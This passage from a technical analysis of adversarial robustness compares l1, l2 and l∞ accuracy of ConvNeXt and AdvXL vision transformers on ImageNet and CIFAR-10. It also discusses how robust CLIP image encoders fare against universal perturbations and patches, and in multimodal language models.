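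| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem, tested at 224 pixels | 77.0% | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| The same network, tested at 320 pixels | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| AdvXL ViT-H/14 | 83.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 (1 billion parameters) | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

The first two rows are the same network, but its l1 accuracy is 11.6 points higher at 320 pixels, where there are twice as many pixel values and the l1 budget is still 75. At 224 pixels, ConvNeXt-L does slightly worse in l1 than ConvNeXt-B. The survey *Adversarial Training* lists 33.8% for ConvNeXt-L, but that is the score at 320 pixels, so it doesn't show that ConvNeXts become more robust in l1 at the largest size.

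The two AdvXL models ended their training with 6.4 million samples at 336 pixels and were probably tested at that size too. If so, the l1 radius of 75 allows the same average change per value as a radius of 33 at 224 pixels. The fair comparison for ViT-g is then the second row, which it leads by 12.9 points in l1. Its lead over the first row is 24.5 points, but about half of that would be due to resolution.

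ViT-g's accuracy on clean images is only 5.7 points higher, which can explain at most 5.7 of the 12.9 points. The l1 attack lowers ConvNeXt-L's accuracy by 44 points and ViT-g's by 37. AdvXL's models are therefore more robust to l1 attacks, as well as more accurate on clean images.

The improvement is harder to attribute to scale, because the comparison also switches from a ConvNeXt to a ViT, and ViTs already transferred better at smaller sizes. Singh and colleagues' ViT-B with ConvStem had 32.1% l1 accuracy, ten points more than ConvNeXt-L, both at 224 pixels. The two AdvXL models are a cleaner test of size because they were trained on the same data with the same schedule. ViT-g beats ViT-H by 1.2 points in l∞ but by only 0.7 in l1, which is about the sampling error on 5,000 images. If scale did raise l1 accuracy, the data probably contributed more than the last increase in model size.

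*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later reported 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, half a percentage point above ViT-g's l∞ score. The abstract doesn't include the norm or the radius.

### Why CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may differ

The most obvious difference between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests is the l1 radius. Allowing for image size, a radius of 75 at 224 pixels is about an eighth of a radius of 12 on CIFAR-10, and at 336 pixels it is smaller still. The CIFAR-10 test may be too hard to show an improvement. On ImageNet, XCiT-S did well at a radius of 75 but kept only 2.7% accuracy at 255. The l∞ training radius also differs, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and Kang and colleagues found that l∞ training at larger radii can transfer less well to l2.

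Architecture probably also matters. All five CIFAR-10 networks with l1 results are ResNets or WideResNets. On ImageNet, these architectures also gain little l1 robustness from size, and Wide-ResNet-50-2 is hardly better than ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, the ViT-B/2 has 2.2 points more l2 accuracy than the WideResNet-70-16 trained with the same number of synthetic images, but only 0.6 points more l∞ accuracy. Testing that ViT against l1 attacks at several radii would help separate the effect of architecture from that of the dataset.

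The added data also differ in kind. Diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 can generate millions of new images, but they learn only from the same 50,000 photographs. DataComp-1B adds over a billion real images with captions, covering far more than ImageNet's thousand classes. Nobody has yet trained the same architecture on both kinds of data and measured l1 accuracy after each increase in data.

### Robust encoders for vision-language models

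Many vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder, and several groups have made it more robust by fine-tuning it on l∞ attacks. TeCoA does this with ImageNet labels and FARE without labels. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) tested such encoders with universal perturbations, which are single patterns added to every image. The fine-tuned encoders resisted l∞ patterns but remained vulnerable to l2 patterns and to adversarial patches, which replace a small area of the image.

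Against a TeCoA encoder, the l2 attack succeeded 27.0% of the time on average over eight datasets. The rate was 13.9% on ImageNet, the dataset used for fine-tuning, and 46.4% on a set of traffic signs, so robustness in a norm not used in training may be weaker on unfamiliar kinds of images. The attack is weak because it applies the same pattern to every image, and AutoAttack in l2, which fits the perturbation to each image, would probably succeed more often. *X-Transfer Attacks* describes training against several kinds of perturbation as unexplored for CLIP.

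AdvXL's encoders have since been used in larger systems. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares multimodal language models that use different robust image encoders. In one set of tests with l∞ attacks at 4/255, the average score was 51.2 with AdvXL's ViT-H and 40.9 with FARE, although FARE did slightly better on clean images. Both encoders were trained against l∞ attacks, so these tests don't show whether AdvXL's l1 robustness carries over to the larger system.
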